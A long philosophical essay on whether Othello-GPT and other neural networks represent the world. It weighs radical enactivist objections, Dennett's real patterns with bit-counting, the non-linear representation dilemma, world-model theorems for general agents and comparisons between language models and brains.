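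Fenoglio's main targets are not Othello-GPT but Yann LeCun's plans for systems that learn to predict abstract summaries of what they observe, and Ben Goertzel's Hyperon, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. A supporter of LeCun could say that such summaries keep only what matters to the task, much as human understanding does. Fenoglio answers that the designer chose the task, so nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct. The same criticism could be made of Othello-GPT, whose encoding of the board becomes less accurate late in the game. Whether this is a defect or a sensible simplification depends on the objective that researchers gave the network.

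But a standard can apply to a system that didn't choose it. Bees didn't choose to depend on nectar, and a dance that sends them to an empty field still fails. If the network's standard doesn't count because it came from outside, Fenoglio needs to explain why one set by natural selection does, or accept, as Hutto and Myin do, that bees' signals have no content either. Fenoglio is less opposed to representation than they are, because he follows Brandom in allowing that it occurs and denies only that it comes first in explaining meaning.

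### Nothing at stake

The fourth objection concerns what kind of thing a network is. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that exaggerated claims about language models rest on the assumptions that a language is a complete thing whose essential features a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. On their enactive view, using language requires a body, participation with others and precariousness (the speaker is at risk if things go wrong), and language models have none of these. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objected that he knew of nobody who held either assumption.

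This criticism of their opponents may be fair, but the point about precariousness doesn't depend on it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make it more precise by setting three conditions for an autonomous agent:

- Individuality: the agent's own activity produces and maintains it.
- Normativity: the agent generates its own norms or goals.
- Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings.

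Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models don't meet the conditions on individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the one on asymmetry. A model's activity doesn't produce the model or even affect it. But they see the models as more than mere statistics, and call them "interlocutor" automata, or libraries that talk, which can carry out purposeful tasks without having purposes of their own.

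Othello-GPT fails by the same standards. Bad predictions don't make it starve or break down, and after training they don't change it. The training penalty matters to the researchers, who want a network that works.

But something can represent without being an agent. Chalk marks on a tree stump can be false even though nothing is at stake for the chalk. Enactivists will reply that the marks get their content from the forester, who does have something at stake, and that a network would need norms of its own to have content of its own.

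Biology makes the argument about stakes harder to maintain. In Millikan's theory, a bee's dance can be false because of what such dances did for earlier colonies, whatever the mistake does to this bee. An enactivist could reply that the colony, at least, has to keep itself alive. This would give precariousness a role in explaining where biological norms come from, but it wouldn't show that selection by training can't produce norms in another way. The argument is therefore convincing about agency, but much less so about whether an inner state can misrepresent a disc.

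### The sense-making dilemma

Some people working in the embodied tradition now think the tradition should change because of language models. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* starts from the claim that using language competently requires sense-making, the meaningful perspective that a living being has on its world. Language models use language competently but aren't alive. So either they are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or this competence doesn't require sense-making.

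*Sense-Making Reconsidered* disputes the 2024 claim by Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser that no AI system comes close to "realizing relevance", or working out what matters in a situation. Much of the support for that claim came from the failures of earlier AI. Dreyfus, for example, had argued that storing millions of facts wouldn't tell a machine which of them were relevant. According to the paper, language models have now effectively overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge.

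Enactivists could respond by separating competence from sense-making. The paper warns that a strict separation undermines the claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, because competence would be possible without that experience. It therefore recommends accepting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment. Enactivists would then have to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

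Durt and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this conclusion. If a model's competence depends on patterns that living people created, then it depends on those people's sense-making, even if the model does none itself. This seems a better response than declaring the models sense-makers, because it explains why their competence is greatest where people have written most. But it needs evidence that the patterns fully account for the competence, and inner models that go beyond the patterns would count against it.

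Othello-GPT poses a milder form of the dilemma. Few enactivists have said that producing legal moves in a board game requires a living perspective, so they give up little by accepting that this skill doesn't involve sense-making. But the network is an example of competence that doesn't depend on patterns of human use. If researchers found the same independence in a system with much broader abilities, enactivists could no longer reply that its competence is borrowed.

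### What could count against the no-content reply

Evidence can weaken the other three objections. The failed colour labels and the random games have already weakened two of them. Researchers could try to answer the third, the argument about stakes, by building a system that meets its requirements, one that maintains itself and depends on its own predictions.

Such evidence is harder to find against the claim that board states have no content. Suppose Othello-GPT sometimes encoded a disc wrongly without any edit, and then made exactly the mistakes that would follow from that encoding error. This would be the best possible natural example of misrepresentation, but Hutto and Myin could call it a malfunction. If later layers detected and repaired the encoding error, they could call that a further function.

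Evidence of social behaviour would not refute them either. Researchers have reported that language models interacting with one another settle on shared conventions. If such groups developed content, this would fit Hutto and Myin's view that content comes from social practice. Fenoglio would not concede even that much, because he thinks conventions among machines count as norms only if people at some stage treat them as such. For him, taking part in a practice is a matter of position, so "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

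A convincing philosophical account of how functions give rise to truth conditions would defeat Hutto and Myin's argument. Experiments could bear on it only if Hutto and Myin said what, besides membership in a community, marks a person's thought as having content. Perhaps the mark is that people treat a conflict between what they think and what they find as a reason to revise what they think. Researchers could look for something similar in a network trained only on moves. They could give it a move that is illegal on the board it encodes but would be legal if one disc belonged to the other player, and check whether it changes its encoding of that disc and uses the new encoding consistently from then on. Othello-GPT, which was trained only on legal games, might well not do this.

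If a network passed, Hutto and Myin would have to accept that it has content without social practice, or say that the mark was never sufficient for content. If they hold that only taking part in a social practice could be sufficient, no result from a network trained alone on random games could count against their view.

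## Whether a learned world model is a real pattern or a useful description

Radical enactivists can accept that Othello-GPT contains a structure matching the game and deny only that the structure is true or false of anything. But someone might doubt that the structure is there at all, because researchers chose to describe the network's activations in terms of squares and discs when they could have described them as 512 numbers or as the effects of a list of moves. The board may be just a convenient summary of those activations.

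In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked the same question about beliefs. People predict one another very well by attributing beliefs and desires, but it is unclear whether anything in a brain corresponds to a belief. Dennett defended a milder realism than most philosophers, who assumed that beliefs either exist or don't. He developed his view using simpler patterns.

### Noisy bar codes

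Dennett had a program print six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, forming five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also added noise, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst, which looks like random dots.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, sending a picture of 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits, but a sender could instead state the rule for a bar code pattern and list the dots that break it.

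The saving depends on the noise. If a share p of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits. At 50% noise, using the rule saves no bits, so Dennett is reluctant to say that the pattern is there, even though the same program printed all six pictures.

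Data can also contain rival patterns. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones relies on the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his rule is longer and harder to apply. Both get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong, since the better choice depends on how much calculation each rule takes and how dangerous mistakes are.

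One way to compare the two descriptions is by total length, counting both the rule and its exceptions. For a picture of 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits and Jones's 823, so Brown's description is shorter overall if his rule is less than 565 bits longer than Jones's. Brown's advantage grows with more data because he states his rule only once.

### The Game of Life

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and all other cells turn off or stay off. Anyone can predict the whole future of the grid by applying this rule to every cell.

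A "glider" is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. No cell moves, but the shape does, and a person who knows about gliders can predict its position faster than by calculating each cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

In principle, a vast arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone predicting its next move from the basic rule would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could just look for a good move. This prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine, but Dennett thinks avoiding so much calculation is worth some errors.

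Othello-GPT resembles this arrangement, but researchers have looked for the board inside the network as well as in its behaviour. Dennett contrasts his view with Jerry Fodor's, on which beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Fodor thought these structures were sentences in a language of thought, and nobody has found such sentences in Othello-GPT. Still, the probes and edits provide evidence of inner structure, which Dennett's view does not require.

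### Counting bits in Othello

A board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so describing it takes 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101 bits. A transcript of 60 moves takes up to 60 × log₂ 60, or about 354 bits. One list of 512 activations takes 16,384 bits at 32 bits per number.

| Description | Bits | What it takes to predict the next output |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after one layer | 16,384 | The rest of the network |
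| Transcript of 60 moves | up to 354 | The whole network, or the rules and a replay of the game |
| Board ("mine", "yours", "empty") | 101 | The rule for legal moves |
| List of legal moves | 60 | Nothing more |

These lengths need some care. There are about 10⁵⁸ possible games, so numbering every game would take only about 193 bits each. Early in a game, the transcript is also shorter than the board, since 17 moves take about 100 bits. Before the last layer, one list of activations doesn't determine the output, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves.

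A short description is of little use unless it predicts something. Someone who has the transcript can work out the network's exact output, but only by running the network, whose 25.3 million parameters take about 810 million bits. With the board, they need only the rule for legal moves, which a program of about a thousand characters (8,000 bits) could state. They would predict that the network spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. This would miss small differences between the probabilities, but the network's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 positions. Like Jones, they would accept a little noise in return for a much smaller program.

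The list of legal moves is even shorter and predicts the next output just as well. But two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so the list is not enough to predict the outputs after that. Researchers also can't use it to predict what will happen if they flip the encoded disc on D5. The board takes only 41 more bits to describe and allows both kinds of prediction.

Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules, so a list of those rules could also describe it. A square, a direction and the number of opposing discs to capture specify each arrangement that can make a move legal. There are 960 of these, because 76 of the 1,036 arrangements mentioned earlier belong to the four central squares, which are full from the start. At about 12 bits per arrangement, the list takes about 11,500 bits, somewhat more than the general rule. A list of what the network's neurons do would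 be longer still, but it could predict mistakes. For example, the neuron that responds to certain moves on A4 sometimes marks a square as "yours" when it isn't. Someone who knew this would, like Brown, use a longer rule and make fewer wrong predictions.

On Dennett's view, the general rule and the local rules can both describe real patterns. They are rival accounts of how the network computes, but both refer to squares and to who owns the discs, so neither is an alternative to describing the network in terms of the board.

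The bit count supports the claim that the board is a real pattern, but not that the network represents a board. If researchers replaced "C5 is mine" with "direction 19 is active" throughout their account, the rules would be just as short and the predictions just as good. The account is short because it uses 64 three-way states with certain rules relating them. The word "disc" helps only because readers already know Othello.

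### Ways to keep the word "representation"

Egan would say that this is what content is for. On her view, "the network represents a white disc on D5" is a gloss on a computational theory that is complete without it. She therefore keeps the vocabulary of representation. Her view is anti-representationalist only in denying that content explains anything within the theory, and the bit count gives her no reason to abandon that denial.

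The philosopher Mark Sprevak has examined a fictionalist view of neural representation. On this view, scientists can talk about representations without treating that talk as literally true, much as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Fictionalists hope to avoid explaining where content comes from while letting scientists keep a useful way of speaking. Egan can call an attribution of content correct for a given explanatory purpose, whereas a fictionalist doesn't assert it at all. Fictionalism is therefore anti-representationalist about what exists, although it keeps the language of representation.

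A fictionalist has to explain why the story that Othello-GPT represents the board works so well, even for boards that no legal game could produce. The natural answer is that the network's activations have the structure the story describes. But then only the content is fictional, and the fictionalist agrees with the radical enactivist about nearly everything in this case except whether to keep the word "representation".

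In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, representations are inner states that have identifiable effects on behaviour or help to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, a model represents a target by standing for it, as a scale model stands for a bridge. Duede thinks it is trivial that deep networks have representations in the functional sense. He thinks they also represent their targets in the relational sense, because their inputs and outputs stand for features of those targets.

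It is harder to say whether a network's parts represent parts of its target. In a simple regression that predicts weight from height, nearly every term stands for something. But physicists have also modelled fluids with a lattice gas, which reproduces large-scale flow even though its grid and discrete time steps correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Duede argues that, on the available evidence, we should treat deep networks as highly idealised models like the lattice gas. He concludes that we generally have no good reason to assign meanings to their parts. He considers the claim that only a whole network represents anything, but only as one interpretation of distributed representation.

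Duede argues that any change in training alters what every unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect a unit to have a stable meaning. The Othello evidence mostly avoids this problem because it concerns directions in activation space rather than individual units. Hazineh and colleagues found the same "mine" and "yours" coding in networks they had trained themselves, and researchers have edited activations to test the encoding of particular squares. Duede's claim is about deep networks in general, so one well-studied exception doesn't refute it. But the exception does provide the kind of evidence he asks for, which is evidence about the parts that doesn't assume from the start that they represent. He wants people to use the word "representation" more carefully, but he isn't an anti-representationalist.

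### Finding any algorithm in any network

The most serious technical objection concerns the mapping between a network and its supposed world model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of showing that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding edit to the network.

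Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of symbols both match or both don't, and "no" otherwise. An algorithm could check each pair and then compare the two results. Given A A and B C, it finds that the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so it answers "no". If we replace the second result with the one from another input, whose second pair is F F, the answer becomes "yes". To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs and use the map to find the part of the activations that supposedly holds the second result. They copy that part from one run into the other, convert everything back into ordinary activations and let the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

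Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. Another is that every output can be produced by some setting of the activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself and then set the activations to produce the right answer.

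The experiments support this. With nonlinear maps, the researchers scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The score reached 100% on models with random weights. The researchers also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

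If such maps were acceptable, even an untrained network would contain an Othello board, and theorists could choose which algorithm to attribute to it, which would support instrumentalism. Allowing only linear maps removes this problem, but linear maps would miss information that some networks seem to encode nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be, and this is the dilemma in their title.

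### How far the Othello evidence limits the choice

The Othello studies left much less freedom in choosing the map. Nanda and colleagues trained their linear probes only to read the board from the network's activations, but editing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the network's predicted moves to fit the new board. Nobody had adjusted the directions to make the edits work, so a search for successful edits can't explain the result. Li and colleagues had also made successful edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, so no game could have supplied the right moves for them.

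Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes for their edits, so the objection applies more directly to their work. But the same kind of probe did far worse on an untrained network, so it evidently wasn't powerful enough to find a board in just any network. Sutter and colleagues similarly found that as their language models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. So even if some map fits every network, the complexity of the simplest good map can still be informative about a particular network.

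Millhouse (2021) had already proposed a criterion of this sort as an alternative to Dennett's. His criterion is how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. He argues that if the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. This rules out interpretations in which the mapping, rather than the system, supplies most of the pattern's structure.

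A linear probe is fairly large by this standard. It has three directions for each of 64 squares and 512 weights for each direction, which makes 98,304 weights, or about 3.1 million bits. Listing 31,000 boards would take about as much space. But the list would cover only those boards, while the probe works on any number of new ones without getting longer, just as Brown has to state his rule only once.

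The dilemma still applies, on a smaller scale, to disc colour. A linear map can recover whether a disc belongs to the player to move, but not whether it is black or white, so whether Othello-GPT encodes colour depends on whether we allow a slightly more complex map. The edits favour "mine" and "yours", but they don't show how complex a map can be before it computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The case that the network represents the board doesn't depend on a precise limit, though.

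### Two structuralist accounts

Structuralists in the philosophy of science are interested more in the relations a theory describes than in the things related. Two recent papers apply this approach to neural networks. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asks what machine-learning researchers assume when they write about structure. Culcu classifies these assumptions by whether researchers treat a network's components as things in their own right, whether they think its structure is discovered or imposed, and whether they regard a discovered structure as empirical or mathematical.

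Culcu classifies three of five papers under structural idealism, the view that people impose structures for purposes such as prediction. None fits structural realism, the view that structures exist independently and science discovers them. This is very weak evidence of how the field thinks, because one person classified all the papers and chose them partly for being accessible, and none is an Othello study. Even good evidence of what researchers assume wouldn't show what their networks contain.

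Culcu more usefully suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different designs should converge on similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of seven language models trained on Othello gives some support for convergence. But the models were trained on the same task and data, so they could have converged on a convenient shortcut.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (April 2026) makes a claim about the networks themselves. In this account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable principles connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. Structural understanding also requires that relations in the model preserve the relevant relations in the target.

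To separate a model from memorised data, the paper combines Dennett's criterion with a measure called minimum description length:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to specify the data once the hypothesis is known. A hypothesis compresses the data if L(H) + L(D | H) is less than the length of the data alone. Jones and Brown's descriptions fit the same formula, with the rule as H and the exceptions as the extra information.

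The paper's clearest example is a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 60% of them. A table of the answers for those training pairs would take about 52,000 bits and wouldn't help with the other pairs, while the very short rule covers them all. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the rest for a long time before its accuracy on them rose sharply. By the end, a few frequencies accounted for much of the pattern in its scores, as one would expect if the scores depended mainly on the sum.

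The paper also requires that the principles connecting a model to its target be in place when the system is deployed and operate automatically as part of it. A probe that researchers train afterwards can provide evidence that the system carries certain information, but the system itself can't read the probe. The same requirement rules out crediting a network with an algorithm that Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps supply. Othello-GPT can therefore be credited with choosing legal moves but not with producing a readable board, which is the researchers' work.

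None of this is an argument against radical enactivism. The paper sets aside the general problem of how a state can be about something and assumes that states of physical systems can be about things through their role in prediction and action. It mentions covariation, functions and Dennett's real patterns as possible explanations. Hutto and Myin could accept that the board is a real pattern and still deny that any of these is enough for content.

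## What artificial networks show about animals and people

Most anti-representationalists were writing about animals and people, so even if Othello-GPT represents its board, refuting them also requires an argument that connects networks to organisms. One argument is that the network proves representation is possible where anti-representationalists had ruled it out. Another is that anything that predicts well, whether a network or an animal, has to mirror its world. A third is that language models' activations resemble recordings from human brains, so what is true of the models may also be true of the brains.

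### Proof that representation is possible

A single network can refute only a very general claim, such as the claim that no physical system represents anything unless it has a body or a language. Othello-GPT has neither, so if it represents which player's disc is on square D5, that claim is false regardless of how animals work.

Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, counts Hutto and Myin, Di Paolo, Chemero, Favela and van Gelder as global anti-representationalists, who hold that no cognitive process involves representations. Their claim is only about cognition, and Facchin knows of no anti-representationalist who denies that utterances, paintings and stop signs represent. A global anti-representationalist could therefore say that Othello-GPT doesn't think, and that its model of the board is an artefact that gets its meaning from people, as a stop sign does. This reply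 is a little strained, since nobody put the model into the network and nobody read it before Li and colleagues trained their probes.

Hutto and Myin come closest to the strong claim because they tie content to social practices, and a network trained alone on random games has not taken part in any. But they deny that the network's states have content, so the proof will convince only people who already disagree with them.

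Even a successful proof would provide little evidence about animals. A pocket calculator can do long division without a brain, but that doesn't show how a child does it. Similarly, Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around without a map, but not whether a rat does. Facchin reads Clark and Toribio as making this point against the anti-representationalists of the 1990s. Clark and Toribio allowed that someone might one day explain reasoning about absent things without representations, and objected only that nobody had yet done so.

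### The pressure to mirror the world

We could learn more about organisms from networks if both faced a problem with only one kind of solution. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that they do. His example is a greyscale photograph with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. The number of possible images of that size far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, so nothing could learn the right response to each one separately. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light-sensitive cells, has this problem.

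An animal or a network can cope only by treating many images alike, for example by responding the same way when a cat is a few pixels lower or slightly tilted. This works because an animal in the image is still a cat after it moves. Poldrack concludes that anything that behaves intelligently must contain inner states that correspond systematically to the structure of the world, whether they came from evolution or learning.

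The argument rules out memorising every case, but Brooks and van Gelder never proposed that. Brooks's robot Allen also faced far more inputs than it could have memorised. Twelve sonar sensors that each distinguished 100 distances would give 10²⁴ combinations. Allen handled any of them by treating each echo as a push and adding up the pushes. This rule suited a world in which robots bump into nearby things, so Allen had what Poldrack calls an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, but it had no model of the room. Bechtel might say that the total push stood in for the obstacles, but his notion of representation also covers the governor.

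Like Chemero, Poldrack separates the question of whether representations exist from whether they help to explain behaviour. He thinks representations have been very useful in research on vision, but that researchers have learned more about how the brain controls movement from dynamical approaches. So he could agree with van Gelder about the best way to explain some abilities.

### A theorem about general agents

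Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of a shared pressure into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They present the theorem as an answer to the question, raised by Brooks's work, of whether an agent can become generally capable without learning a model of its world.

In their framework, a world consists of states, actions and the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. A world model is a good enough estimate of these probabilities. An agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of success at every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals, anyone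 can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, so δ is 0. The error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 51 steps, and at most 0.01 for goals of up to 5,001. If the agent guarantees only half the best possible chance of success, the 0.1 bound requires goals of up to 101 steps.

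The proof has the agent bet on its own results. Suppose that pressing a lever releases food with probability 0.3, and the agent will press it ten times. Before it starts, it must bet that it will get food either at most k times or more than k times. The chance of getting food at most twice is 38%, and the chance of getting it at most three times is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 2 or less and on "at most k" when k is 3 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.3.

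Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any of this information. This fits Brooks's experience with Allen, whose bottom layer responds only to what is near it now. In simulations of a world with 20 states and five actions, the average error of the estimates fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

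### Why the theorem may not apply to animals

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A rabbit sees only part of its field, the seasons change what it finds there, and it can't return to an earlier state once it dies.

The assumption about goals is harder to defend for animals. The proof requires the agent to succeed at the either-or goals that test each probability, though not at every possible goal. Nobody has shown that rabbits face enough tasks of this sort under natural selection. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, acknowledges that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states its goals never test. If a rabbit's survival depends on only a few distinctions, the rabbit can get by with a very partial model, which Brooks was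 willing to allow.

Nayebi relaxes other assumptions, requiring the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks and letting it choose its actions partly at random. He shows that to succeed, an agent that sees only part of its world needs a memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to clearly different futures. This version is probably the most relevant to animals, because it concerns what an agent has to remember once it can no longer observe the evidence.

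*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to partly hidden worlds. Oddly, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After placing its bet, the agent can do no better than move at random, and it may reach its goal without being able to tell. This is possible because the goals concern the actual states of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden world.

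Animals seem to face both kinds of goal. Natural selection favours animals that eat real food, while each animal learns from tastes and smells. So selection might push a species towards information about food itself, even where learning pushes each animal only towards regularities in its own experience. The difference matters to Facchin, who requires a representation to be about something in the world, such as a face, and not about the image it casts on the retina. In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, he gives this requirement as one reason to deny that a robot's predictive controller contains representations.

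Even for agents that meet all the conditions, the theorem shows only that their choices carry information about the world. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show how an agent uses its model, such as whether it plans with it. An enormous table listing a first action for every goal would meet these conditions, and someone could calculate the lever's probability from it, although no entry stands for that probability. Poldrack's argument makes such a table implausible in an animal because it would be far too big. Together, the arguments make it likely that an animal with many long-range goals has compact inner states that carry information about its world, but they don't show that any of those states could be false.

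Richens and colleagues similarly criticize an older result. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would presumably make Watt's governor a model of its engine. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way, and a regulator that responds identically to every state also meets that condition.

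### Language models and brain recordings

The argument from likeness has the most data behind it. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading sentences or listening to stories. Two sets came from fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, and one came from electrodes on the surface of the brain. For each model, the researchers used some of the text to fit what amounts to a linear probe, which predicted brain activity from the model's internal activity, and tested it on the rest.

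The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in the responses to sentences. Explainable variance excludes the part of the recordings that the researchers attribute to noise. If noise limits the best possible correlation to 0.3, a model that reaches 0.3 scores 100% while accounting for only 9% of the variation in the recordings.

Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, but models that scored better on other language tasks did not. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. They also found that a model's architecture contributed substantially to the match, so training to predict words can't explain all of it.

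Antonello and Huth, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, dispute the conclusion about prediction. The layers of a language model that best predict the next word are not the layers that best match brain activity. They suggest that language models learn features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that a brain would need these features whether or not it predicts words.

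The match may also depend on fairly simple features. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, an overview of a journal's special issue, describes how Kauf and colleagues altered the sentences to test this. They found that the meanings of the words mattered more to the match than word order or grammar. A model could therefore score well without processing sentences as people do.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2024, when they reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Sentences from one passage could be in both the fitting and the test data, and brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading. On the main fMRI recordings, a measure that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models. The figure of nearly 100% is therefore a poor guide to how similar models and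 brains are.

The main weakness of the argument is that a language model and a reader's brain could match just because they respond to the same sentences, and better data wouldn't remove it. In the same way, two trees in a valley have similar rings because they lived through the same droughts. A forester can predict one tree's rings from the other's, but neither tree represents the weather. The match is also with people who have mastered a language, and radical enactivists already accept that such people have thoughts with content.

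Vision research compares networks with animals that have no language. Poldrack describes work by Yamins and DiCarlo, who trained networks to label images and then used them to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys that saw the same images. Early layers best matched early visual areas, and later layers best matched later ones. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images for particular neurons, and these images made the neurons fire much faster than any available natural image did. This is better evidence that the network resembles the visual system, because the designed images could easily have failed. But it shows only what the neurons respond to, and Ramsey objected that responding to something isn't the same as representing it.

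Similarity between a network's activations and an animal's neural activity also doesn't establish what would make a state correct or incorrect. Small changes to a picture of a panda can make a network label it "gibbon". Poldrack says that this is clearly an error, because we know that people trained the network to classify images correctly. But the training objective isn't part of the activations, so a monkey's neurons could match the network's perfectly and we still wouldn't have a standard for judging the monkey's states. That standard would have to come from the monkey's own learning and evolution.

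### The network cannot look at the board

The biggest difference between Othello-GPT and an animal is that the network never perceives the board, so it can't look at it again, as Brooks advises. Its internal model of the board may show only what a system does when researchers cut it off from the world it has to deal with. Facchin argues that the information an organism needs is generally available in its surroundings. If he is right, we can't infer much about ordinary cognition from a network that has no access to the board.

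However, the network has access to every earlier move each time it predicts the next one, and it still computes the state of the board. This shows that an inner state can be useful even when all the information is available, because the information may be in a form that is hard to use. For example, no single move shows who owns square D5, and many different sequences of moves can give it to the same player.

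Besides tasks involving absent things, Clark and Toribio counted as representation-hungry any task that depends on signals too varied or complex to guide behaviour directly. One of their examples is recognising the pope's belongings, since a ring and a robe share few visible features. The state of square D5 is a similar case for the network, because very different sequences of moves can produce it.

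This answer seems right, but it doesn't show that the network's situation is typical. A person at a real board can see at a glance who owns D5. Animals can also make a problem easier by moving closer or leaving a scent trail, whereas the network can only process the list it receives. The network is a better model for tasks in which an animal must combine scattered evidence than for tasks like avoiding a wall.

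Clark and Toribio's macaques face a task of that sort. A high-ranking female often decides fights by supporting monkeys that groom her. Long after seeing an animal groom her, other monkeys still avoid challenging it. Their task is harder than the network's in one way, because they have no transcript of past events to consult. Something in them must therefore have changed when they saw the grooming.

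Researchers could test how much it matters that Othello-GPT has no board to look at by letting a network look up the state of any square, with a small penalty for each lookup. If the network's internal representation of the board weakened as the penalty shrank, Othello-GPT would be poor evidence about animals that can look at their surroundings. If the network kept computing the board even with no penalty, this difference between Othello-GPT and animals would matter much less.

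### Matching recordings and edits in animals

To claim that an animal does what Othello-GPT does, researchers would need the same kinds of evidence from both. They can already make simple edits in brains. Poldrack describes a 2019 experiment in which Marshel and colleagues stimulated neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with light, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that wasn't there. In 2012, Liu and colleagues reactivated cells in the hippocampus that had been involved in a frightening experience, and the mice showed fear in a new place. In 2017, Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-sensitive areas in people, who reported illusory faces.

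Poldrack thinks it is hard to explain such behaviour without representations. But these edits are more like propping up the arms of a centrifugal governor than flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, where the effect depended on the surrounding discs.

A comparable experiment might use a maze with several gates. A mouse waits in the dark while a series of sounds opens and closes the gates. Each sound switches one gate, and also the next gate along if that one is open, so the mouse has to keep track of the whole series. Then it runs for food. Researchers would record from many neurons, train a linear probe to decode which gates are open, and do the same with a network trained on the sequences of sounds and runs.

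Researchers would then edit the decoded state of one gate in both the mouse and the network. The mouse should choose a route that would be best if only that gate had changed, even for combinations of gates it had never met. As a control, researchers would stimulate the same number of other neurons. The edit would be much harder in the mouse than in the network, where researchers can read and set every activation. In a brain they can record only a sample of the neurons, and different variables tend to change together. Poldrack describes how Engelhard and colleagues dealt with variables changing together in mice running a virtual maze. They fitted a statistical model that separated the contributions of sights, movements and rewards to each neuron's activity.

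Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from edits can be circular, because anyone who assumes that an agent adapts consistently to an edit has already assumed that it has a causal model. The warning is fair, but in the maze, as in Othello, researchers would observe whether the agent adapts consistently instead of assuming that it does.

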